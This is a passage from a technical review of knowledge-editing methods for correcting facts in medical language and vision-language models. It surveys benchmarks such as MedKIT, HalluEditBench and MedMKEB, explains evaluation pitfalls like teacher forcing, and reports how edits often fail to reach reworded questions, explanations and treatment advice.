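AlphaEdit did the most damage to medical knowledge. After 100 edits, accuracy on the medical subjects in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, fell by 9.5 points in Llama-8B, 9.3 in Llama-3B and 28.3 in Qwen. On non-medical subjects, the Llama models lost only about 3 points. Qwen's scores on TriviaQA and GSM8K rose, so a team that checked only general abilities would have missed the problem. Medical knowledge may be damaged most because the keys of medical facts resemble those of the edited facts, and AlphaEdit's Wikipedia sample may do little to protect them.

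MEMIT did serious damage even sooner. Twenty bare-answer edits cut Llama-3B's accuracy on the medical subjects from 63.7% to 33.0%. But MEMIT is designed for batches, and these tests applied the edits in sequence. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that MEMIT worked best when it made all the edits in a single batch. When they used it to edit 100 general facts in five batches of 20, each new batch undid many of the earlier edits. Even in a single batch, fewer than 30% of 1,000 edits succeeded.

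Newer methods are designed to stay stable over long sequences of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) introduces StableEdit, which beat an earlier method on MedCF's counterfactual edits in two of three models without tuning for medicine.

#### Editing the same fact again

When guidance changes after an edit, someone has to edit the same fact again. Gu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 general facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They edited in the right answers, replaced them with false ones, and then put the right ones back. With the editing method AlphaEdit, the model picked the right answer from a list 79.4% of the time after the first round but only 56.8% after the third, although the target answers were the same. It would be safer to keep a copy of the unedited model and apply the full, updated list of corrections to that.

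The edits also often failed when the input contradicted them. After the first round, adding a passage that supported the model's original answer cut the share of right choices from 79.4% to 5.9%. A patient who pastes in an outdated leaflet might undo a correction in the same way.

### Why published success rates run from under 50% to 98%

AlphaEdit's published efficacy in 8-billion-parameter Llama models depends heavily on the test:

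| Edits | How the test scores an answer | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 counterfactual edits of general facts (Fang and colleagues) | The new answer is more probable than the old one | 98.9% |
| 1,000 edits of general facts (Gu and colleagues) | Token match, with the right answer supplied along the way | 96.2% |
| The same edits | AI judge | 84.4% |
| The same edits | Exact match with a freely written answer | 78.0% |
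| Single edits of real medical errors (Chen and colleagues) | Choice of four options, final answer only | 62.3% |
| The same kind of edits | Choice of four options, with reasoning first | 43.9% |

Scoring doesn't explain the whole range, because the facts and the number of edits also vary. But the three middle scores for general facts come from the same edited model and still differ by 18 points.

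#### Token matching and free generation

Many editing papers score answers with teacher forcing, a technique also used in training. The test program checks the model's prediction for one token of the answer. Whatever the model predicted, the program then inserts the right token and moves on to the next one.

Suppose a model splits "4,000 mg" into the tokens "4", ",", "000" and "mg", and would still answer 6,000 mg after a failed edit. Its first token, "6", is wrong, but the program replaces it with "4", and the model then predicts ",", "000" and "mg". The failed edit scores 75% because three of the four tokens match. This is also why Gu and colleagues' unedited model scored 45.7% with teacher forcing but only 18.1% when it wrote its answers freely.

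Yang and colleagues measured how much each of these shortcuts adds. They edited Llama-3-8B on 3,000 questions from QAEdit, a benchmark they built from ordinary question-answering datasets. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it. The FT-M method fine-tunes a single layer.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
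| Add a task instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Let the model write its own answer | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Have an AI judge mark the whole answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Let the model decide when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

The last step causes the biggest drop for the three methods that change the original weights. The usual test cuts the output to the length of the right answer, which hides whatever follows. The edited models often repeated themselves or added something irrelevant or false. One answered "April 1st" correctly and then continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". If the right answer were 4,000 mg, a model that wrote "4,000 mg, or 6,000 mg for severe pain" would pass the usual test. Some of these failures, such as repeating a name, are not dangerous.

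GRACE failed much earlier, probably because the added instruction changed the hidden state that it compares with its stored keys.

Across all the methods and three models, average efficacy on QAEdit fell from 95.6% in the usual test to 38.9% in the realistic one. The paper's headline figure of 38.5% is for Llama-2-7B alone. Efficacy dropped similarly on two older benchmarks, so the new questions weren't the main cause.

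More recent methods do better when the model writes freely. In *KLOD* (2026), after 3,000 counterfactual edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama, three methods scored at least 99.6% on the edited questions but only 48 to 62% on reworded questions. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reversed the meaning of questions and found that edited models often still gave the new answer. A model with this defect might reply "4,000 mg" when someone asks which daily dose is too high.

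Teacher forcing is particularly misleading for models that reason before they answer. *CRANE* (2026) describes an edit that scored almost perfectly under teacher forcing, but when the model wrote freely, it considered the new fact in its reasoning and rejected it.

#### Counterfactual targets and real errors

Correcting a real error may be easier than making a counterfactual edit, because related facts in the model support the true answer. It may also be harder, if the model has learned other falsehoods that fit the error or has learned little about the subject. In Yang and colleagues' realistic test, efficacy averaged 55.7% on the counterfactual benchmark and 38.9% on the real errors in QAEdit. The two benchmarks differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't prove that real errors are harder to fix, but it is a reason not to assume that counterfactual results will carry over to them.

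#### Whether the model was wrong to begin with

Some benchmarks include questions that the model could already answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that an unedited Llama-2-7B scored 37 to 61% on three popular ones. If a model is right on a share b of the questions before editing and a share a afterwards, and the edits break none of its right answers, the share of errors they fix is

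(a − b) ÷ (1 − b).

On one benchmark, a fine-tuning method called FT-L raised accuracy from 61.35% to 66.70%, which amounts to fixing about 14% of the errors. The final accuracy alone doesn't show the share of errors fixed, because it also counts what the model got right before the edit.

What the model already knew before editing makes little difference to scores near 100%. ROME raised the score on another benchmark from 47.40% to 97.37%, so it fixed at least 95% of the errors by that test's standard. Such high scores must be due more to lenient scoring or easy questions than to prior knowledge.

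Huang and colleagues built HalluEditBench from errors they had confirmed in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. FT-M had scored about 100% on older benchmarks, but it corrected only about 60% of these errors in two of the models. GRACE had the highest efficacy overall, though it scored near zero in Yang and colleagues' test. HalluEditBench measures efficacy with the exact question used for the edit, which favors GRACE. GRACE did worse than the unedited models on reworded, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions.

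The benchmark also tests whether a correction lasts when the model is challenged. After the model answered, the researchers told it that it was wrong and asked again, up to ten times. Llama-2-7B soon stopped giving the corrected answer, whichever editing method was used. Llama-3-8B kept giving it after edits with ROME, MEMIT and FT-M.

Health is one of the benchmark's nine domains. Huang and colleagues plot the health scores without listing the numbers, but report that efficacy varies widely between domains and models, so an overall average is a poor guide to efficacy in health. They also removed every question with more than one right answer. Many questions about contraindications would have been removed for this reason, so the benchmark provides little evidence about correcting them.

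### A checklist for reading a success rate

1. Find the unedited model's score on the same test, with the same format and order of options. If it isn't zero, work out the share of errors fixed.
2. Check whether the edits corrected real errors or replaced true facts with false ones.
3. Look for teacher forcing, which papers may describe as token-level accuracy. Prefer a test in which the model writes its own answer and decides when to stop.
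4. Find out what counts as a success. It may mean only that the new answer became more probable than the old one. The choice can also favour one method: *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) found that multiple-choice scoring on one benchmark seemed to favour MEMIT.
5. For multiple-choice tests, compare the score with guessing. With four options, 30% is barely a result.
6. Look for reworded and negated questions, and for a test in which the model reasons before it answers.
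7. Check how many edits the model had received when the test took place, and whether the researchers retested the earliest ones after the last.
8. Look for damage to medical knowledge in particular, and read some of the model's free text. A general benchmark can miss both lost medical facts and a model that no longer writes sentences.
9. Note the number of questions and the size of the model. A score of 50% on 50 questions could easily be 36% or 64%, and a result from a model with 8 billion parameters may not hold for a much larger one.

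## Testing whether a corrected fact reaches explanations and treatment advice

Patients are more likely to ask a model which treatment to choose than what a trial found, so a correction has to change answers to questions that don't mention the corrected fact. The most detailed medical test of this is MedKIT, a benchmark that Thede and colleagues built from cancer trials. Several of the methods they tried taught models to answer a direct question about a new trial result, but none made the models' open-ended explanations or treatment recommendations noticeably more consistent with that result.

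### One update, five kinds of question

MedKIT contains 6,196 comparisons between treatments from HemOnc.org, a curated database of cancer treatments. The comparisons come from studies published between 1960 and 2026. Each comparison names a disease, a clinical setting, two treatments and an endpoint (the outcome measured, such as survival). A label gives the result: superior, inferior or no difference.

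One example in the benchmark compares two adjuvant chemotherapy regimens for colon cancer, which patients receive after surgery to lower the risk of the cancer returning. FULV combines fluorouracil and leucovorin, and IFL adds irinotecan. The benchmark labels FULV inferior to IFL for disease-free survival. That label partly reflects a curator's judgement and isn't treatment advice, so a medical team would need to check the trials before editing it into a model.

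MedKIT tests each update in five ways:

| Test | What the model has to do | Answer that agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | Choose whether FULV is superior, inferior or no different to IFL | Inferior |
| Reworded | Answer the same question in two other wordings | Inferior |
| Reversed | Choose whether IFL is superior, inferior or no different to FULV | Superior |
| Open comparison | Compare FULV and IFL in its own words | An explanation that favours IFL |
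| Recommendation | Describe an adjuvant treatment for colon cancer, with drugs, doses and timing | Advice that doesn't prefer FULV to IFL |

The recommendation request names neither regimen, so the model has to bring up the comparison unprompted.

The score on the first three tests is the share of correct labels. For the other two, GPT-4o rates the answer's agreement with the comparison from 1 to 5. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 4 turns this rating into a score from 0 to 100%, so a neutral rating of 3 becomes 50%.

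The experiments used 283 updates from 2025 onward, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Thede and colleagues applied them in date order, in 48 weekly batches, to five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and two medical models, MedGemma-4B and Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B.

The researchers compared 12 methods. MEMIT and AlphaEdit change existing weights. GRACE, IKE, MEMOIR and WISE keep corrections in a separate memory or in added parameters. LoRA-Merge, O-LoRA and SEEKR continue the model's training with adapters, and SEEKR also replays earlier updates. The remaining three are retrieval systems.

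### The gains stop at open questions

The table shows how far each method changed the scores, in percentage points, averaged over the five models:

| Method | Same question | Reworded | Reversed | Open comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Score before updates* | *35%* | *41%* | *40%* | *67%* | *47%* |
| MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | −59 | −19 |
| AlphaEdit | −10 | −17 | −18 | −59 | −21 |
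| WISE | +14 | +7 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| GRACE | +46 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| IKE | +51 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 |
| Continued training (three methods) | +59 | +47 | +24 | −2 | −1 |
| Keyword retrieval | +11 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 |

These averages come from the paper's model-by-model results. In its main text, the gains for continued training are lower (49, 36 and 19 points on the first three tests), but the pattern is the same.

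After a successful GRACE edit, a model would call FULV inferior when asked the original question, but would usually return to its old answer when the question was reworded. With MEMOIR or continued training, the model would usually give the corrected answer to a reworded question and sometimes to a reversed one. With any of these methods, the model would be no better than before at comparing the two regimens in its own words or recommending a treatment.

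The gains on reversed questions show that the models learned something about the direction of the comparisons. A model that had only learned to answer "inferior" whenever the names FULV and IFL appeared together would get the reversed question wrong. Across the benchmark, a model that learned only such associations would be right only where the label is "no difference", which is 43% of cases. MEMOIR brought the models to about 54% and continued training to about 64%.

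MEMIT and AlphaEdit lowered scores on open comparisons from 67% to about 8%, close to the lowest possible, and the decline grew as updates accumulated. AlphaEdit had held up best over 100 edits in Chen and colleagues' tests, so the result may depend on the kind of fact. Both methods tie a new answer to a single subject, which suits a fact like "the side effect of primaquine" better than a comparison between two regimens.

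The same gap appears outside medicine. Thede and colleagues tested four methods on WikiBigEdit, a benchmark of changing facts from the database Wikidata, using Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-4B:

| Test | GRACE | MEMIT | MEMOIR | SEEKR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | +75.5 | +38.1 | +52.2 | +41.9 |
| Reworded | 0.0 | +22.8 | +38.1 | +20.2 |
| Several steps of reasoning | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −1.9 |
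| Neighbouring facts | 0.0 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −0.9 |

### Putting the evidence in the input

Open questions might be too hard for models this small. As a control, Thede and colleagues gave the unedited models the correct evidence in the input. One version apparently supplied the comparison itself, and the other the study's abstract.

| Evidence in the input | Same question | Reworded | Reversed | Open comparison | Recommendation |
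|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comparison | +60 | +53 | +16 | +20 | +34 |
| The abstract | +28 | +19 | +23 | +19 | +40 |

The paper summarizes these results as gains of 20 to 50 points, although individual models ranged from a 5-point loss to a 65-point gain. One appendix calls the gains on open tasks weak, which seems inconsistent with the numbers. Recommendations improved by 20 to 49 points, depending on the model and the version of the evidence.

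The control shows that the models can use a comparison in an explanation or recommendation and that the scoring can detect it when they do, which rules out two explanations for the failure on open questions. On reversed questions, the models gained only 16 points even with the comparison in the prompt, about the same as the 14 they gained with MEMOIR. Much of the weakness on these questions therefore seems to come from the models' trouble with reversing a comparison, whether it comes from an edit or the prompt.

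But the control also hints at which regimens to discuss, because the model is given text about FULV and IFL just before it recommends a treatment. An edited model gets no such hint, so it might have learned the comparison and still recommend something else. The control therefore gives an upper limit for recommendations that even a perfect edit might not reach.

### Why retrieval did so little

Ordinary retrieval performed far worse than the control. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question, found the right abstract among its top three results for 40% of the original questions but for none of the recommendation requests, which don't name the treatments. Dense retrieval, which compares numerical representations of the texts, found the right abstract for 27% of the original questions and 3% of the recommendation requests, and it barely changed any of the scores.

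BM25 found the right abstract for 49% of reworded questions, a higher share than for the original questions, but scores rose only on the original ones. Missed documents therefore can't fully explain why scores on the reworded questions didn't rise. The paper suggests that the models also struggled to use what the search found.

An agentic search system found more of the right evidence but scored no better. It often returned a study of the right disease in the wrong setting, such as metastatic instead of adjuvant treatment. Even with the right study, the model often failed to work out which treatment had done better. All three systems searched trial abstracts, so the results are weak evidence about how well retrieval from a short, current guideline would work.

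### Earlier updates and other knowledge

A model that is updated with new evidence every week also has to retain earlier updates, so Thede and colleagues retested a sample of them after every second batch. The first two columns below combine the original, reworded and reversed questions, which is why GRACE's gain is lower than in the main results. The last column shows the change on comparisons for other cancers or settings.

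| Method | Latest updates | Earlier updates | Unrelated cancer comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | +11 | −3 | −27 |
| AlphaEdit | −14 | −19 | −38 |
| GRACE | +11 | +13 | 0 |
| IKE | +19 | +2 | +1 |
| MEMOIR | +47 | +17 | +2 |
| LoRA-Merge | +39 | +16 | −6 |
| O-LoRA | +49 | +21 | −6 |
| SEEKR | +51 | +30 | −4 |

GRACE lost none of its gain, but that gain barely extended beyond the original wording. MEMOIR lost almost two thirds of its gain. Among the stronger methods, SEEKR kept the most, probably because it replays old updates during training. A hospital using any of these stronger methods would have to keep retesting its old corrections.

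Continued training caused small losses on average, but much larger ones in Bio-Medical-Llama. That model's scores fell by 21 to 31 points on unrelated comparisons, where the other four models stayed within 1.4 points of their original scores, and by 9 to 22 points on open comparisons. An average over several models therefore can't show that a method is safe for a particular one.

Results were similar on tests of general abilities, such as reasoning and following instructions. Across three groups of these abilities, AlphaEdit reduced scores by 53 to 82%, MEMIT by 26 to 39%, and continued training by about 4 to 6%.

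### Can a model judge treatment advice?

The results for open questions depend on GPT-4o's ratings. To check these ratings, two clinicians independently rated 100 answers using the same instructions. The table shows rank correlations, where 1 means two sets of ratings put the answers in the same order.

| Pair | Open comparison | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The two clinicians | 0.76 | 0.62 |
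| GPT-4o and the clinicians' average | 0.83 | 0.64 |

GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. When both clinicians gave the same rating, GPT-4o's rating differed from theirs by an average of 0.31 points on the five-point scale for comparisons and 0.43 for recommendations. Six other AI judges sorted the methods into largely the same broad groups, with the control that received the evidence in its input at the top.

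Recommendations are hard to score. The clinicians agreed only 62% of the time on which of the two treatments, if either, an answer preferred, and GPT-4o matched them in 51% of cases. Small differences between methods on this test therefore mean little, although the much larger gains in the control are probably real.

The scoring also can't register a correct edit when the model rightly recommends a third treatment that is better than both FULV and IFL. Such an answer offers no evidence about the comparison, so it would probably be rated neutral, or 50%, and a correct edit would have no reason to change it. The average before any updates was 47%, which suggests that many answers mentioned neither treatment. The flat results on open comparisons are stronger evidence of a gap, because those questions name both treatments.

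A real recommendation also depends on the patient's health, side effects and evidence from several trials. MedKIT reduces each trial to one label that omits the size of the benefit and its uncertainty, and its judge doesn't check doses or contraindications. Its results come from one specialty and small models. Thede and colleagues chose each method's settings mainly for accuracy on the original question, so other settings might have transferred better.

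### Why a model can recall a fact but not use it

For GRACE and IKE, the likely cause is that a reworded or open question often doesn't match the stored correction, so the model answers as if no edit had been made.

That can't explain the failure after continued training, which puts the fact into the weights. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on new biomedical facts, for example that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets it. They then asked questions that join two facts, such as which drug targets the genes expressed in embryos. The models recalled about 99% of the single facts but answered only 8 to 18% of the joined questions correctly.

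Next, they took the hidden state for the subject of a question the model had answered wrongly and copied it from one layer into another layer of the same model, trying every pair of layers. With the best pair, accuracy on joined questions rose to between 32 and 54%. Copying adds no new information, so the model must already have held what it needed, but in a layer where its reasoning couldn't use it.

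Dai and colleagues propose that training often stores a new fact in very early or very late layers, while models combine facts mostly in the middle layers. Once the model can recite the fact, its training error is close to zero, so further training does little to move the fact to the middle layers. In the FULV example, the model might produce "inferior" only in its last layers, too late to use it in a longer comparison.

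The copying experiment overstates how much a practical repair could recover, because it uses the right answer to pick the best layers. It also leaves about half or more of the joined questions unanswered. But the explanation led to a training method that makes a subject's representation in the middle layers resemble its representation in deeper layers. The method improved accuracy on joined questions in all four models tested and nearly doubled it in Qwen2.5.

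MEMIT and AlphaEdit have a further problem, since they made the models worse at open questions than they were before. Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A layer's output varies a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If s is the typical size of the output in one direction and an edit shifts it by c, the relative change is

R = |c| ÷ s.

A shift of 0.1 changes a direction with s = 10 by only 1%, but it is ten times the normal signal in a direction with s = 0.01. In the measured layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest direction was more than four million times as strong as the weakest. An edit that is small overall can therefore overwhelm the weak directions, and later layers pass the distortion on. The theory doesn't show that the weak directions carry anything important, so it offers a possible but unproven explanation for the collapse in MedKIT.

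### Training a model to use the new fact

Another possible cause is that editing methods never give the model practice in using the fact. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) criticises them for treating each fact as an isolated unit. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, tested a remedy on two larger models, Qwen3-32B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It has three steps:

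1. An AI model turns the new fact into a short news story that explains how it came about. One story reports that McDonald's has a new chief executive, the fictional Robert Sterling.
2. The model to be updated writes several dozen questions that need the fact but ask about something else, such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?"
3. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers these questions with the story in its input. Another copy, the student, learns to give the same answers, usually without the story.

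The student's training minimises

D(p_teacher(r | c, q) ‖ p_student(r | q)),

where q is the question, c the story and r a response. D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It reaches zero when the student, without the story, gives each response the same probability as the teacher does with it.

The main comparison covers 38 realistic updates, such as new heads of government, and 341 counterfactual ones. These are the results for Qwen3-32B when it reasoned step by step before answering:

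| Method | Realistic: direct question | Realistic: several steps | Realistic: two or three new facts | Counterfactual: direct question | Counterfactual: several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 17.5% | 3.6% | 20.8% | 35.5% | 14.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 96.5% | 83.5% | 37.5% | 99.3% | 27.1% |
| Teacher and student, direct questions, answers only | 98.2% | 92.0% | 84.4% | 75.5% | 41.8% |
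| Teacher and student, direct questions, with reasoning | 100% | 44.4% | 45.8% | 99.4% | 60.8% |
| Full method, answers only | 98.2% | 94.4% | 99.0% | 72.3% | 43.6% |
| Full method, with reasoning | 100% | 89.8% | 58.3% | 97.9% | 83.0% |

"Answers only" means that the student copied just the teacher's final answers. "With reasoning" means that it copied the steps as well.

A model can clearly both recall a new fact and use it, at least for facts like these. For realistic updates, any kind of further training produced most of the improvement over AlphaEdit. Training on multi-step questions raised the score on ordinary multi-step questions only from 92.0% to 94.4%. It helped much more on questions that combined several new facts, although that test has only 32 questions.

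Reasoning before answering can undo much of an edit's effect. After editing with AlphaEdit, Qwen3-32B gave the new fact for 96.5% of the realistic updates when it had to answer immediately, but for only 17.5% when it reasoned first.

The best form of training depended on how strongly the new fact contradicted what the model had already learned. Training the model to copy only the teacher's answers worked well for realistic updates. With counterfactual updates, the model often brought up the new fact in its reasoning but then treated it as fictional and reverted to the old one. Training it to copy the teacher's reasoning largely prevented this. A medical correction falls somewhere between the two kinds of update, because it is true and fits other true facts but contradicts what the model has learned, so a team would have to try both methods.

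The stories also mattered, because when Gao and colleagues replaced them with single sentences, the teacher's reasoning sometimes included remarks that it was going along with a doubtful claim. The student then learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption. This fits the earlier finding that editing with rationales works better than editing with bare answers.

The method needs a manageable amount of compute for a short list of corrections. On the realistic updates, it took 0.6 GPU-hours per fact for Qwen3-32B and 1.1 for Llama, so 50 corrections might take about 30 to 55 GPU-hours. The researchers found no loss on the MMLU exam, but the models occasionally applied a new fact where it didn't belong, which could be dangerous if the fact were a dose limit.

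Slocum and colleagues also got implanted facts to carry over to other tasks by fine-tuning on synthetic documents. A model taught a false baking temperature for cakes used it when writing code for a smart oven. AlphaEdit usually failed such tests. In Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, barely weakened beliefs implanted with documents. The variety of the documents seemed important to the method's success.

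Fine-tuning can still destroy a model's ability to reason if the training examples are unsuitable. In *CRANE*, the image-reading model Vision-R1 stopped producing properly structured reasoning altogether after edits with ordinary fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE. Gao and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters, but their models could still reason through multi-step questions, so the adapters themselves are probably not the cause.

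None of these successes involved treatment advice. They also came from models several times larger than those in MedKIT, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the training and how much from model size. Running the teacher-and-student method on MedKIT's updates, with both small and large models, would help separate the two effects.

### Applying the test to a dose limit

A team that has corrected the paracetamol limit can build a similar series of questions. It might include the original question, a rewording, a yes-or-no version ("Is 5,000 mg a day safe for an adult?"), a request to explain the limit and a request for advice on treating a bad cold. The team should put each question to the model before and after the edit, and also to the unedited model with the NHS text in its input. When the edited model fails, that last result helps to show why:

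| Unedited model with the NHS text | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The correction hasn't reached this kind of question | Training that practises using the fact, or retrieval |
| Wrong | The model can't apply the fact even when it has it | A stronger model, or a separate program that adds up doses |

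## Correcting models that read medical images

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Its vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, and a small network, the projector, converts these into a form that the language model can process alongside words. The language model then writes the answer. A wrong answer can therefore start in the vision encoder, in which case correcting a stated fact may not help. The correction also has to work on other patients' scans that show the same finding, since the scan that revealed the error will rarely come up again.

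### Errors of seeing, naming and knowledge

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) but the model reports a pulmonary nodule (a small round spot in the lung). Two further prompts, each in a new conversation, help find the cause. One asks the model to describe the area without diagnosing it. The other asks, without the image, what a pleural effusion looks like on an X-ray.

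| Description of the scan | Answer without the image | Likely error | Repair to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the pale area at the base of the lung | Right | Seeing | Further training on many scans, or an edit to the vision encoder |
| Right | Right | Naming: the model doesn't connect what it sees with the term | An edit that includes the image, tested on other scans |
| Right | Wrong | Knowledge | A text edit |

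Missing medical knowledge may be the least common cause of errors when models read medical images. For *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists sorted 100 wrong answers about brain images. They attributed 51% to faulty reasoning from features the model had identified correctly, 27% to misread features, 13% to invented findings and 9% to missing medical knowledge. Misread features and invented findings, both errors of perception, together made up 40%. The proportions could differ in other specialties, and the sorting is imperfect because it relies on what the model writes. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) likewise classifies only errors that appear in the model's written reasoning.

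*MedEvo* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a model hints while it retries questions it got wrong, then trains it on the successful attempts. The hint tells the model to look again at part of the image after a visual error, or supplies a narrow medical cue after a knowledge error. But more training doesn't always improve a model's vision. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning appeared to make image captions worse, with severe errors rising to 85%.

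### Testing an edit to one X-ray

*MedMKEB* illustrates its tests with the same two findings. In its example, the X-ray shows a nodule and the edit changes the answer to pleural effusion, because the benchmark uses counterfactual edits. If the X-ray really showed an effusion, the tests would be:

| Measure | Image | Question | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The edited X-ray | "Which abnormality does the boxed area show?" | Pleural effusion |
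| Generality, text | The edited X-ray | The same question in other words | Pleural effusion |
| Generality, image | Another patient's effusion | The original question | Pleural effusion |
| Locality, text | The edited X-ray | "Is the heart enlarged?" | The same answer as before |
| Locality, image | An X-ray of a different abnormality | The original question | The same answer as before |
| Transfer | The edited X-ray | "What is a possible complication of this condition?" | A complication of pleural effusion |

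The image locality test is essential because a model that learned to answer "pleural effusion" to every question about a boxed area would pass the efficacy test and both generality tests without using the image.

### MedMKEB: near-perfect edits that don't carry over

*MedMKEB*, published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, has 6,987 questions and 13,060 images covering 19 body parts and 16 types of imaging. Each edit replaces the right answer with the most similar wrong option. The experiments used three general and three medical models, whose language models had about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. These are the results of single edits to the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision:

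| Method | Efficacy | Other images of the same finding | Unrelated text questions | Unrelated images | Follow-on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the last language layer | 100% | 100% | 34.4% | 35.8% | 25.6% |
| Fine-tuning the projector | 93.9% | 92.6% | 97.9% | 43.0% | 24.5% |
| IKE | 99.95% | 99.95% | 60.3% | 16.7% | 42.4% |
| SERAC | 57.1% | 57.0% | 100% | 11.5% | 26.0% |
| MEND | 99.97% | 99.99% | 98.3% | 87.0% | 23.2% |

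MEND scored almost perfectly in every column except the last, which covers follow-on questions about a fact linked to the new answer, such as a complication or treatment. On follow-on questions that need a single step, MEND scored 23.2% and the unedited model scored 22.5%, which suggests that the edit carried over to linked facts little or not at all. IKE did better, probably because it puts the new fact in the model's input, but it changed most answers about unrelated images.

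The scores for other images are suspiciously close to those for efficacy. The edits may have worked so well on new images because the models responded to the question and ignored the image. *MedMKEB* can't rule this out, since its unrelated images come with different questions.

The benchmark also adds misleading text to some questions, such as a false appeal to a World Health Organization guideline. After editing with MEND, HuatuoGPT-Vision still gave the edited answer to 95.6% of these questions. When the projector was fine-tuned instead, the rate fell from 93.9% to 73.9%.

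### MultiMedBench: understanding and reasoning

*MultiMedBench* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides clinical tasks into understanding and reasoning. Understanding tasks combine one or a few images with details of the case. Reasoning tasks require the model to compare several images, for example to follow how a lesion changes. The benchmark first circulated in 2025 as *MultiMedEdit* and also appeared at AAAI in 2026. It has 6,418 training items and 2,751 test items, all questions that one medical model had answered wrongly. Wen and colleagues then edited three other models, which may have been able to answer some of these questions correctly before editing.

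For HuatuoGPT with 7 billion parameters, single edits gave these results:

| Method | Understanding: efficacy | Reworded | Reasoning: efficacy | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction in the prompt | 1.7% | 2.4% | 9.5% | 26.9% |
| WISE | 89.2% | 81.6% | 75.5% | 69.6% |
| LoRA | 90.3% | 88.7% | 81.5% | 77.9% |
| GRACE | 54.2% | 0.1% | 52.9% | 2.2% |

LoRA and WISE did worse on reasoning in all three models, but the choice of model mattered more. LoRA's efficacy on understanding tasks was only 18.5% in Qwen2-VL. The prompt method almost always failed in HuatuoGPT but reached 97.5% in LLaVA-OneVision. A hospital therefore couldn't choose a method based on results from a different model.

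WISE, LoRA and GRACE preserved at least 95% of unrelated answers, but the test was easy. It used general trivia, such as who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and everyday photographs, such as one of kitchen cabinets, so it would have missed damage to answers about other scans. The generality test used only reworded questions, so it doesn't show whether a correction holds for another patient's scan.

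All the edits changed only the language part of the models. In one case, LLaVA-OneVision failed to link the even density of an enlarged liver on a scan to metabolic disease, and a WISE edit corrected its answer. The paper presents this as evidence that a language edit can improve image-based reasoning. The result is consistent with the model having lacked medical knowledge, but one multiple-choice answer can't show that it now reads the liver correctly.

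### M3Bench: other patients, other scanners and later visits

In *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026) introduced M3Bench, a benchmark with 16,276 questions about 1,398 images. They edited each model to correct its own errors and tested the result in ten ways. Some tests use a different type of scan or imaging protocol, others use scans with several findings, and one uses a later scan of the same patient.

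For a set of test questions, the main scores are

generality = wrong answers that the edit fixes ÷ answers that were wrong before,

locality = 1 − (right answers that the edit breaks ÷ answers that were right before).

Zhu and colleagues compared two gradient-based editors, MEND and LoRA, with two memory-based ones, GRACE and BalancEdit. BalancEdit stores an edited copy of a layer for each correction and uses it when a new question comes close enough to the stored one. The six models had 2 to 34 billion parameters. This table averages the results for the four medical models after 200 sequential edits:

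| Test | MEND | GRACE | BalancEdit | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 16% | 48% | 66% | 87% |
| Generality: reworded question | 24% | 24% | 55% | 70% |
| Generality: another image of the same finding | 31% | 53% | 56% | 89% |
| Generality: another type of scan | 11% | 10% | 34% | 50% |
| Generality: finding appears alongside others | 7% | 18% | 25% | 48% |
| Locality: other questions about the same scan or disease | 36% | 51% | 67% | 8% |
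| Locality: same question, unrelated scan | 37% | 44% | 42% | 59% |
| Locality: another type of scan | 71% | 84% | 73% | 54% |
| Locality: other findings in the same scan | 8% | 9% | 37% | 26% |
| Follow-up scans without a new error | 54% | 59% | 53% | 62% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that corrections made by gradient-based editors transfer well but damage unrelated answers, while memory-based editors preserve those answers but have trouble with combinations of findings. This resembles the trade-off in text-only models. The contrast mostly applies to LoRA and BalancEdit, because MEND rarely corrected even the original error. But when the question stayed the same, LoRA preserved answers about unrelated scans better than BalancEdit.

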